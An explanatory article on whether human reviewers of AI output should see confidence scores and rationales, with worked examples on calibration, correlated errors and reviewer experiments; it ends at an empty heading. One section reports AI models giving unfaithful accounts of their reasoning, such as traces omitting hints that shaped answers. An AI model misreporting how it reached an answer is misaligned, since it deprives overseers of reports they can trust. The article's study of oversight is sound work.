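# Withholding AI Confidence Scores and Rationales to Keep Human Reviewers' Errors Independent

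## What an AI shows a reviewer, and what it means to err independently

In human review of AI output, a person (the reviewer) judges a case on which an AI system has also given an answer. Radiologists read scans that software has already marked, moderators look at posts that a classifier has flagged, and paid raters check what chatbots write. The AI's answer often comes with a confidence percentage, a highlighted region or a paragraph of reasons, and the interface's designer has to decide how much of this the reviewer should see. Review is most useful when the reviewer gets right the cases that the AI gets wrong. It is disputed whether the extra material helps reviewers do this or leads them to repeat the AI's mistakes.

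### The four parts of an AI's output

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant that checks a sentence from a chatbot's reply before a human rater decides whether it is accurate. The team built it at Google DeepMind to compare different displays. The assistant splits the sentence into factual claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, writes a short assessment of each claim and then rates the whole sentence. One sample display, about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, has four parts that a designer could show or hide separately.

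| Part | What it is | In the strawberry display |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The AI's answer itself | "Accurate" |
| Confidence score | How likely the verdict is to be right | "high (95%)" |
| Rationale | An account of why the AI gave this verdict | Adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and 100 g of strawberries provide 58.8 mg, so the fruit is a good source |
| Evidence | Source material without the AI's interpretation | Verbatim quotations from three web pages, with links and search results |

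The rationale and the evidence are easy to confuse because both are text about strawberries, but here they disagree. One of the three quotations given as evidence puts the vitamin C content of fresh strawberries at a highly variable 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. The rationale's figure of 58.8 mg is above that range, and at the bottom of the range 100 g would cover only an eighth of the daily need. The verdict may well still be correct, but a rater might notice the disagreement by reading the quotations and would not see it in the rationale alone.

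The evidence also depends on the AI, which chose the search terms and the quotations. Jain and colleagues guaranteed that each quotation came word for word from its web page, but still warned raters that it could be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

### How a confidence score comes about

The oldest kind of score is a classifier's output probability. A program that sorts moles into benign and malignant computes a raw number for each class, then rescales the numbers to be positive and add up to one. If "malignant" comes out at 0.83, the interface can show 83%. A language model does the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so scoring an answer of several tokens requires a rule for combining their probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) =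 0.6. Kim and Kang also found that the score depends heavily on the text placed before the answer. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the same answers scored 0.149 on average after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, so no single number is the model's probability for an answer.

Many commercial models do not expose token probabilities. One alternative is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers. The DeepMind assistant gets its score this way. It runs 50 times, each time as far as the verdict, and a program discards badly formatted attempts, leaving about 33 usable ones on average. The majority rating becomes the verdict, and the share of usable attempts that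 agree with it becomes the score. If 38 of 40 usable attempts had rated the strawberry sentence accurate, the display would show 95%. A model that makes the same mistake on every attempt also gets a high score.

The remaining method is to ask the model. A prompt can request a percentage or offer a list of phrases with fixed meanings. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), "Likely" stands for 60 to 70% and "Almost certain" for 90 to 100%. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They concluded that the model forms a representation of confidence as it completes its answer and draws on it later when it writes the score. This representation also carried information that the token probabilities did not. These findings give some reason to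 take stated confidence seriously, though not in every model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small open models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

Confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the verdicts scored at 80% are correct. Suppose an assistant judges 1,000 sentences and scores 800 of its verdicts at 95% and 200 at 60%. If the scores are calibrated, 760 of the 800 and 120 of the 200 are correct, which makes 880 correct verdicts and 120 wrong ones. Forty of the wrong verdicts are scored at 95%, and a reviewer can't tell them by score from the 760 correct verdicts at 95%. If the assistant instead scored every verdict at 88%, its scores would still be calibrated, but they wouldn't help a reviewer decide which verdicts to check more carefully.

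For this reason, researchers usually report two measures. The first, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into bands by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy. If only 90 of the 200 sentences scored at 60% were right, the gap in that band would be 15 points. Since the band holds a fifth of the cases, the overall error would be 3 points. The second, AUROC, is the chance that a correct verdict scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the assistant that always prints 88% and about 0.77 for the one that uses two confidence levels.

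Calibration is hard to achieve and carries over poorly to unfamiliar questions. The training that makes chatbots helpful can spoil the calibration of their token probabilities, and rewording the prompt does not reliably cure overconfidence, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports. Further training helps. *ConfTuner* (2025), for example, rewards a model for writing 67% when its chance of being right is two in three. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect of such training on scores that combine agreement with stated confidence. Their calibration error fell from about 18 points to 10 on questions like those in training, but was still 18 on unfamiliar questions, down from 31. A designer who wants to show reviewers a score would have to check its calibration on the cases those reviewers will see.

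### Rationales, and whether they are faithful

A rationale is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer, and merely plausible if it only sounds reasonable to a reader. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the example of two patients whose records differ only in age. If a model predicts heart disease for one and not the other, age changed the prediction, so a faithful rationale has to mention it.

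Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that mattered most, such as words in a text or a region of a scan. Methods such as LIME and SHAP get them from a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single case. LIME, for instance, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the complicated model's output for each, and fits a simple formula whose weights become the highlights. The highlights therefore describe the simple model, and they mislead wherever it approximates the complicated one badly.

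A reviewer can also ask a language model to explain an answer it has already given. The explanation is new text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the model generates it by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another, in parallel, worked out the last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A reviewer would have no reason to object to that explanation, since the arithmetic is correct, but it does not describe how the model computed the sum.

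A reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many recent models write before they answer, looks more promising because it comes first and can shape the answer. Some traces do, but others justify an answer the model had already reached, a distinction drawn in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025). Anthropic tested this on two 2025 models by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When the hint affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in the trace 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Anthropic called the set-up somewhat contrived and added that omissions might be rarer on harder tasks, where a model cannot do without the trace.

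Reviewers mostly do not see the raw trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of it, which adds another step of rewriting between the computation and the reader.

Rationales still carry some information. Mayne and colleagues studied whether a model's explanation helps an observer, in this case a second AI model, predict the first model's answer on a similar case. For example, an explanation that raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79% cuts its error rate from 30% to 21%, a 30% reduction. Across the 18 models tested, the reduction ranged from 11 to 37%. But 5 to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer model predicted wrongly. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), training can make traces more faithful, so better engineering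 may partly provide the guarantee that is missing today.

Faithfulness matters most to a reviewer when the verdict is wrong. A faithful account of a wrong verdict contains the mistake, so an attentive reader may find it, while an unfaithful account may replace the mistake with steps that look sound.

### Why the second check should err differently

In the earlier example, the AI misjudges 120 of 1,000 sentences. A reviewer who would misjudge 250 of them working alone is less accurate than the AI but can still be useful. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, about 30 sentences should fall in both by chance. With exactly 30 of these shared errors, the reviewer rejects the AI's other 90 wrong verdicts, a catch rate of 75%. If the reviewer's 250 mistakes instead include all 120 of the AI's, the reviewer is just as accurate but catches none of the AI's mistakes.

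Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to teams in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They recommend that the people who try to break a safeguard work separately from those who develop it, to reduce the risk of "shared blind spots".

The reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's if the reviewer is no more likely to err on a sentence when the AI's verdict on it is wrong. One reason they may not be independent is shared difficulty. For example, a false figure may have spread across the web, so that the AI finds it in a search and a reviewer who has never seen the AI's output finds and believes it too. The other reason is influence, which requires the reviewer to have seen something the AI produced. The reviewer might read "Accurate, 95%" and not search at all. Influence can also be subtler. The reviewer might read the rationale about strawberries, look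 up the 58.8 mg, find it in the nutrient database that the AI quoted, and never consider how much strawberries vary.

Hiding the AI's output from reviewers keeps it from influencing them, but some cases are still hard for both the reviewers and the AI. A count of shared errors is therefore not enough to establish that displaying the output caused them, since some would have occurred anyway.

Over-reliance therefore means following the AI when it is wrong, measured against what the reviewer would have done unaided. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI when it is right. Imagine that a display raises our reviewer's mistakes on the 120 wrong verdicts from 30 to 70, and lowers those on the 880 correct verdicts from 220 to 100. The reviewer now judges 830 of the 1,000 sentences correctly, up from 750, but the catch rate falls from 75% to 42%. Whether the display is an improvement depends on what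 the reviewer is there for, and an evaluation that reports only accuracy would miss the drop in catch rate. Reporting only the catch rate would also mislead, because a reviewer who rejected every verdict would have a perfect catch rate but no ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination.

Supporters of showing reviewers scores and rationales argue that nobody can judge well from the verdict alone. A calibrated score lets the reviewer spend time where the AI is likely to fail, and a rationale breaks a large question into steps that a person can check. The argument grows stronger as AI systems take on work that reviewers could not do themselves. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap in ability between AI systems and their human overseers widens, and they do not want to rely on overseers without AI help when the systems are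 sufficiently powerful.

The case for withholding an AI's confidence score and rationale is that the same system produces both of them and the verdict. A mistake in the verdict can therefore carry over into the score and rationale, and a fluent argument for a wrong answer may stop a reviewer from looking further. Palod and colleagues ask whether explanations help people notice that the AI is wrong or persuade them to accept its answer either way. If explanations persuade, the reviewer repeats the AI's verdict and the organisation doesn't get an independent second opinion.

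The effect of withholding an AI's output depends largely on whether the reviewer has anything else to check the answer against. A rater with a search engine can consult the nutrient database and work without the assistant, but withholding the rationale from someone who faces a physics problem beyond their training may leave them with little but a guess. Designers can also use a partial display, which might show the rater the quotations but not the verdict, or delayed disclosure, which shows the AI's output only after the reviewer has recorded a judgment. Delayed disclosure keeps that first judgment free of the AI's influence, but not any later revisions.

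## Measuring whether mistakes are shared

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who never sees its output gets 200 wrong: 35 of the AI's 100 and 165 of the other 900. Since the reviewer errs on a fifth of all the questions, chance alone would produce 20 shared errors. The actual number is 15 higher. The general relation is an identity from probability theory:

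P(both wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(reviewer wrong) + covariance

In the example, the rate at which both parties err is 0.035 = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.015, where 0.015 is the covariance. The covariance is zero when the errors are independent, positive when they coincide more often than chance, and negative when they coincide less often. Its size depends on how often each party errs, so researchers often convert it to a correlation by dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations, here √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 and √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The correlation is 0.125, where 1 would mean that both parties err on exactly the same questions.

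The identity holds whatever the cause of the extra shared errors. Here the cause can't be influence, because the reviewer saw nothing.

### Why separate work still leaves shared errors

The theory of shared difficulty comes from software engineering. Engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program, on the assumption that the versions would fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why failures tend to coincide even if the teams never communicate. They imagined a population of programmers and let θ(x) stand for the share of them whose program would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Taking the average over the inputs that occur in use gives

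P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

This variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. If difficulty varies, one program's failure is a sign that the input was hard, which makes the other program more likely to have failed too.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) shows how large the effect can be, using an example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but they do so 0.37% of the time. When one program fails, the other therefore has a 64% chance of failing on the same input.

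A second version can still be worth having. Littlewood and colleagues recount an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million test cases. The versions failed together clearly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But three versions combined by voting were on average about ten times as reliable as a single version, although some trios did worse than some single versions. The formulas describe averages over many possible programs, so an engineer can't use them to work out how reliable one particular pair is.

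Eckhardt and Lee took both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered programs that come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = mean of θ<sub>A</sub> × mean of θ<sub>B</sub> + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>

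This is the better model for a person and an AI, since there is little reason to expect them to find exactly the same cases hard. If each tends to do well where the other does badly, the covariance can be negative, and the pair then shares fewer errors than independent parties would. Littlewood and colleagues mention a negative value from one experiment, which they call rather contrived, and they currently see no way to justify assuming one in a real application. They also point out that making different errors may not make up for a high error rate. A reviewer who errs on 40% of all questions, independently of the AI, would share 40 errors with it, more than the 35 in our example.

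In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the sentences that were hard for the AI were also harder for people, but people's accuracy fell only about a third as much. The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of the 1,918 sentences. It was right on 60.5% of these and roughly 92% of the rest. The majority votes of raters who had seen none of the AI's output were right on 71.3% of the 280 and roughly 82% of the rest.

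### How to separate influence from shared difficulty

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this theory to human review. They study software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a specialist, who then decides whether to recall the patient. They consider only patients who have cancer, so the only possible mistake is to miss it. The formula for two methods applies to the specialist's search of the X-ray if the specialist hasn't seen the marks, but not if the marks are already there, because the specialist's chance of a miss may then depend on what the software did.

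To describe this dependence, Strigini and colleagues define t(x) as the specialist's chance of missing the cancer in case x when the software has missed it, minus the chance when the software has marked it. In their illustrative figures, t is only 0.04 for easy cases (0.18 minus 0.14) but 0.5 for difficult ones (0.9 minus 0.4). As a result, cutting the software's misses on easy cases to a tenth lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, although nine in ten patients are easy cases. The same improvement on difficult cases, where specialists depend more on the software, lowers it to 17.1%.

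A standard result, the law of total covariance, combines the two sources of dependence. Write a(x) for the AI's chance of being wrong on case x and r(x) for the reviewer's. Then

covariance = mean of a(x)[1 − a(x)]t(x) + covariance of a(x) and r(x) across cases

The first term compares repeated runs of the AI on a single case. If the reviewer errs more often after the runs in which the AI erred, the AI must be influencing the reviewer, because the case and its difficulty are the same in every run. The second term compares different cases. It measures shared difficulty when the reviewer works alone, but it also includes some influence when the reviewer sees the AI's output, because frequent AI errors on a case lead the reviewer to err often on it too.

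This split treats the AI's answer as a random draw. Many systems give the same answer to the same case every time, so a(x) is either 0 or 1. The product a(x)[1 − a(x)] is then zero for every case, and the formula's first term shows no influence even if the reviewer copies the AI.

Looking only at reviewers' decisions after they have seen the output does not solve the problem. Strigini and colleagues warn that a high t for a group of cases may mean only that the group mixes easy cases with hard ones. For example, the software and a specialist who never sees its marks might each miss 80% of the cancers in one half of a group and 20% in the other. The specialist would then miss 68% of the cancers that the software missed and 32% of those that it marked. An analyst who did not know about the two halves would wrongly conclude that the software had a strong effect.

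The practical solution is to compare reviewers with and without a display on the same cases that the AI got wrong. The cases are equally difficult under both conditions, so a difference in the reviewers' error rate beyond chance is due to the display. Researchers can have the same people judge the cases twice, though they may remember them, or randomly assign each person to one condition. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed data from a study of the first kind, in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer support.

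Such comparisons should look at right and wrong AI answers separately. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a standard analysis found that mammography software had no net effect on detection, but a further analysis by Alberdi's group found both helpful and harmful effects, which varied with the professional's skill and the case's difficulty. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. Their estimates imply that advice made people right about 5.5 percentage points more often when the AI was right, and about 5.3 points less often when it was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, accuracy rose overall, but so did the number of shared errors.

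Withholding an AI's output prevents it from influencing reviewers, but the same cases can still be hard for both. Designers who want reviewers to err differently on hard cases need another approach, such as using reviewers with different training or sources.

### A display that raises both accuracy and shared errors

Now suppose the reviewer in the opening example sees the AI's rationale for each of the same 1,000 questions. After reading the rationales, the reviewer comes to agree with the AI on many questions, and is usually right to do so.

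| | Unaided | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Errors where the AI is wrong (100 questions) | 35 | 50 |
| Errors where the AI is right (900 questions) | 165 | 81 |
| All errors | 200 | 131 |
| Catch rate | 65% | 50% |
| Covariance of errors | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| Correlation of errors | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The reviewer makes about a third fewer mistakes but shares more of them with the AI, so the reviewer's errors have become less independent even as accuracy has improved.

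The correlation needs careful interpretation because it also rises when a display only reduces reviewers' errors. If the rationale had removed the same 84 errors on the AI's right answers without adding any on its wrong ones, the catch rate would have stayed at 65%. The correlation would still have risen from 0.13 to 0.24, because the 35 shared errors would have been a larger fraction of all errors. The error rate on the AI's wrong answers is a safer measure of whether a display makes reviewers repeat the AI's mistakes.

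The 15 additional shared errors count as over-reliance, but their number does not show what caused them. In *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues caution that the word "over-reliance" can suggest a wrong cause and so lead to training or procedures that do not address the real causes.

### Telling right advice from wrong

A reviewer who accepts more of an AI's answers may have become better at recognising the right ones, or may just have become readier to agree. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates these two changes. Berger and colleagues apply it to the cases where a person's own answer differs from the AI's, since only there does the advice ask for a change of mind. They take two rates from these cases:

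- the hit rate, which is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right
- the false alarm rate, which is how often the person switches when the AI is wrong.

A function z then converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, a rate of 84% becomes about 1 and a rate of 16% about −1. Discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) are

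d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A d′ of zero means the person switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, and higher values mean the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. A positive c means the person generally tends to reject advice, and a negative c means they tend to accept it.

Working alone, the reviewer in our example disagreed with the AI on 230 questions. The AI was right on 165 of these and wrong on 65. If we assume that the rationale never moves the reviewer away from an answer they already shared with the AI, it led the reviewer to switch to the AI's answer on 84 of the 165 questions the AI got right and 15 of the 65 it got wrong. The table compares this result with two invented alternatives in which the reviewer accepts more advice.

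| Rationale | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | d′ | c | All errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84 of 165 (51%) | 15 of 65 (23%) | 0.76 | 0.36 | 131 | 50 |
| More persuasive | 112 of 165 (68%) | 25 of 65 (38%) | 0.76 | −0.09 | 113 | 60 |
| More informative | 122 of 165 (74%) | 15 of 65 (23%) | 1.38 | 0.05 | 93 | 50 |

The reviewer switches on 43% of the disagreements with the original rationale and 60% with either of the others, so the acceptance rate doesn't distinguish the more informative rationale from the more persuasive one. The more informative rationale adds no shared errors and prevents many other errors. The more persuasive one makes the reviewer more willing to agree without changing discrimination. It adds ten shared errors, but total errors still fall because the AI is right in most disagreements, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't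 prove harm. Berger and colleagues conclude more generally that accepting more advice tends to improve accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it when the person is more accurate.

### Can more information make a reviewer worse?

The strongest theoretical case for disclosure is that an ideal Bayesian reviewer can't expect to do worse because of it. Such a reviewer starts with a probability for each possible answer, revises these probabilities correctly when new information arrives, and chooses the answer that is then most likely to be right.

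A reviewer who thinks a sentence is 70% likely to be accurate, and has no further information, does best to answer "accurate", with a 30% chance of error. Suppose the AI then offers a rationale, and the reviewer knows that rationales look sound for 90% of accurate sentences and 50% of inaccurate ones. If the rationale looks sound, the probability that the sentence is accurate rises to 81%. If it looks flawed, the probability falls to 32% and the reviewer answers "inaccurate". The overall chance of error drops from 30% to 22%.

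Suppose instead that rationales for inaccurate sentences look sound 80% of the time. Then even when a rationale looks flawed, the sentence is still slightly more likely to be accurate than not, so the reviewer answers "accurate" either way and the chance of error stays at 30%. The argument applies to any information, because the ideal reviewer can still give the answer they would have given without it, and they change that answer only when another is more likely to be right. Information can mislead them in a particular case, but they never expect it to make them less accurate on average. On this view, hiding a score or a rationale can't improve the reviewer's average accuracy and may reduce it.

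Real reviewers meet few of these conditions. They may not know how often a wrong verdict comes with a convincing rationale, and reading the rationale takes time they could have spent searching. They may also count the same evidence twice. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer's separate research is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 9 in the reviewer's favour when they disagree. But if the reviewer treats the AI's rationale as a second piece of evidence, independent of the verdict and just as reliable, the odds appear to be 81 to 19 in the AI's favour, and the reviewer gives up an answer that was probably right. Experiments with radiologists have measured departures from the Bayesian ideal.

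These departures show that disclosure can do harm, but not that it usually does. People also err by ignoring good advice. Across their datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and also took too little advice. Hiding rationales would not help a reviewer whose main fault is dismissing sound ones. Finding out whether a given display helps therefore requires experiments with the people who will use it.

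The other reply to the argument holds even for ideal reviewers. The argument is about the accuracy of one person's final answer, and a reviewer may improve that accuracy most by no longer disagreeing with the AI. In the opening example, the AI was right on 165 of the 230 disputed questions. An ideal reviewer who learned the AI's verdicts but could not tell which 165 were right would adopt the AI's answer every time. Their errors would fall from 200 to 100, but the AI would have made all of the same errors, so the catch rate would be zero.

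This is no loss if people use only the reviewer's answer, but it is a serious one if a later step counts the reviewer's vote as separate evidence, for example when an organisation treats an answer as confirmed because the AI and the reviewer agree. In our example, the unaided reviewer agrees with the AI on 770 questions, and 35 of these joint answers (4.5%) are wrong. With the original rationale, they agree on 869, and 50 (5.8%) are wrong. An organisation that knew only the two error rates and assumed independence would have expected 2.7% of the joint answers to be wrong without the rationale and 1.6% with it. Showing the rationale would therefore have made the organisation more confident in the joint answers even though they had become less reliable.

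An organisation could correct for the dependence between reviewers' errors and the AI's if it had measured it, or it could withhold the AI's output until reviewers have made their own judgement. Strigini and colleagues prefer the second approach for mammography, but they doubt that telling specialists to judge first is enough. Unless the set-up prevents it, specialists may look at the X-ray and the software's marks together, perhaps without realising it.

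## Experiments on showing confidence scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to guess from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Several later studies reuse this task. Each record listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and showed how many out of ten people with each attribute earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice records, participants judged 40 more. For each, they gave their own answer, saw any information the AI provided, then chose between their answer and the AI's. Half of them saw a confidence score, which described the AI as "correct 8 times out of 10", for example, on similar people. The scores were calibrated, and the records came in equal numbers from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%.

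Participants who saw no confidence scores switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw scores switched far more often when the score was above 80%, and perhaps a little less often when it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared when participants could use the AI only by handing it the decision without seeing its answer. But participants who saw scores were not significantly more accurate. The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight versions, so it could have missed a small gain.

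### Why trust in the right places may not be enough

Zhang and colleagues think the scores failed to help because the same records were hard for both people and the AI. Working alone, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate in every confidence band, including the lowest. A low score gave people a good reason to doubt the AI but no better answer. On 100 records with a score of 55%, for example, the AI would be right on 55 and a reviewer working alone on 52, so a reviewer who ignored the AI on all of them would make three more mistakes than one who followed it. When scores were high, people already agreed with the AI on most records, so trusting it more could change few of their answers.

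On this account, a score helps a reviewer who has information the AI lacks. Zhang and colleagues tried to create such reviewers by training a second AI without marital status, the most important attribute, and telling participants that they had this extra information. Showing scores still brought no gain. This was a weak test, though, because leaving out marital status lowered the AI's accuracy on ordinary records only from 84% to 83%, so the extra attribute can't have helped much.

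A confidence score describes only the AI's chance of being right, but whether a reviewer should follow the AI also depends on the reviewer's own chance. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated both in *Who Should I Trust*. A program fitted simple rules to each participant's judgments on a sample of records, and the participant then corrected the rules. For each new record, the program applied the rules to similar records with known answers and used the share of correct results as the participant's chance of being right. The main experiment compared five groups, with 289 valid participants in total and an AI that was right 70% of the time.

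| What participants worked with | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's verdict and confidence score | 72.0% |
| The verdict and both likelihoods | 75.8% |
| The verdict, but only after their own answer when they were likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| The verdict, but hidden when they were likelier to be right | 75.4% |

The group that saw the confidence score agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. All three designs that used the person's likelihood did better, although only the 76.7% result was significantly different from the confidence group's. These designs did better because people agreed less often with the AI's wrong verdicts, especially where the program hid some verdicts. When the AI was wrong with a confidence above 70%, the group that saw only its confidence did worst.

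Hiding verdicts also had a drawback. When the AI was right but had low confidence, people in the last group did worse than those who saw its confidence, and Ma and colleagues suspect that they had got used to working without it. The method needs similar cases with known answers and a model of every reviewer. Even then, a quarter of the people who saw both likelihoods said they ignored them.

### Wrong verdicts that come with high confidence

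In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice with a phrase describing the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then revise their answer. The puzzles were hard, and people in a pilot study solved about 26% of them. The simulated AI was right on ten of the 20.

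The researchers called the confidence calibrated if right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. It was calibrated on eight puzzles, miscalibrated on seven, and moderate on the remaining five. Advice with calibrated confidence raised accuracy by 20 percentage points over people's first answers. With miscalibrated confidence, the gain was 2 points, which may not be a real improvement.

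Two ratios show where the difference came from. Among people who had solved a puzzle and then received wrong advice, the ratio of those who gave up the right answer to those who kept it was 0.14 when the AI claimed low confidence and 0.46 when it claimed high confidence. Most people kept their answer in both cases, but considerably more gave it up when the AI claimed high confidence. Among people who had the wrong answer and received right advice, the ratio of those who rejected the advice to those who took it was 5.96 at low confidence and 0.53 at high confidence, so people mostly ignored unconfident advice even when it could have helped. Participants also rated confident advice as more useful, at 2.48 on a four-point scale against 1.87 for unconfident advice, though nobody had told them whether the confidence was justified.

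The 20-point gain is easy to misread because Fregosi and colleagues applied the word "calibrated" to single cases, while calibration is normally a property of many verdicts together. Their "calibrated" group therefore contains no confident mistakes, and a label in that group almost reveals whether the advice is right. Recalibrating a real system can't achieve this, because any calibrated score below 100% includes some confident mistakes. The experiment varied something closer to what *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls metacognitive sensitivity, the tendency of an AI to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The groups also contained different puzzles, everyone saw them in the same order, and nobody saw the advice without a confidence label. The study is therefore good evidence that people follow stated confidence, but it didn't test whether they would have done better without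 it.

### Where the AI's mistakes lie

If reviewers relax when confidence is high and look harder when it is low, the effect of showing scores on how many errors they catch depends on how the AI's errors are divided between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. Suppose an AI makes 120 errors in 1,000 cases. Reviewers who don't see its scores catch half of the errors in each group, so they miss 60. Reviewers who see the scores catch 30% of the errors in the high-confidence cases and 65% of those in the low-confidence cases.

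If 40 errors are in the high band, 28 of them pass, and so do 28 of the 80 in the low band, for a total of 56, slightly fewer than without scores. If 90 errors are in the high band, 63 of them pass, along with 10 or 11 of the 30 in the low band, for a total of about 74.

Scores also affect how reviewers treat the 880 correct verdicts. Suppose reviewers without scores wrongly reject a quarter of these, while reviewers with scores reject 10% of those in the high band and 40% of those in the low band. To fill in the table, we also need the band sizes, which are 800 verdicts scored at 95% and 200 at 60% in the middle column, and 900 at 90% and 100 at 70% in the last column.

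| | No scores | Scores, 40 errors in high band | Scores, 90 errors in high band |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors that pass | 60 | 56 | about 74 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 53% | 39% |
| Right verdicts rejected | 220 | 124 | 109 |
| All reviewer mistakes | 280 | 180 | about 183 |

Both sets of scores are calibrated, so calibration does not prevent the catch rate from falling. The scores in the last column are worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.77. Showing either set removes about a third of all mistakes, but an organisation that employs reviewers to catch the AI's errors should not show the scores in the last column.

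With these catch rates, showing scores does harm once more than 43% of the AI's errors are in the high band. That threshold is the low band's 15-point improvement divided by the 35-point gap between the two bands' catch rates. It depends on the catch rates, which an organisation would have to measure on its own reviewers, but it isn't hard to exceed. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, which also tried a display with only a verdict and a score, the AI made about 111 errors on the 280 low-confidence sentences and about 131 on the rest, so 54% of its errors were in the sentences a reviewer would be least inclined to check. A high band can be very accurate and still contain most of the errors because it contains most of the cases.

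A confidence score can also look informative overall but be of little use when the reviewer and the AI disagree, which is when the reviewer needs it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and Hou (2026) had 23 expert quiz players compete in teams with 16 AI agents. The teams did better than people or AI alone. But when a player and an AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was barely better than chance at indicating whether the AI was right. Easy questions that both get right can make a score look good, even though they leave the reviewer nothing to decide.

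Flagging only the doubtful verdicts may not keep the benefit and avoid the harm, because reviewers would soon work out that the AI is sure of the unflagged ones, and they could relax just as much on those.

The designer can also use the score to choose cases for review without showing it to anyone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a system that sent people 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, so selecting by score did find errors. People who saw the AI's top two answers were much more accurate than unaided people on the 46 questions the AI had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the other 76. The paper interprets this asymmetry as a sign of over-reliance. The lack of a gain isn't over-reliance when measured against unaided work, but it does suggest that seeing the AI's answers helped little on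 the questions where the system most needed human help. The asymmetry did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

### When scores improve decisions

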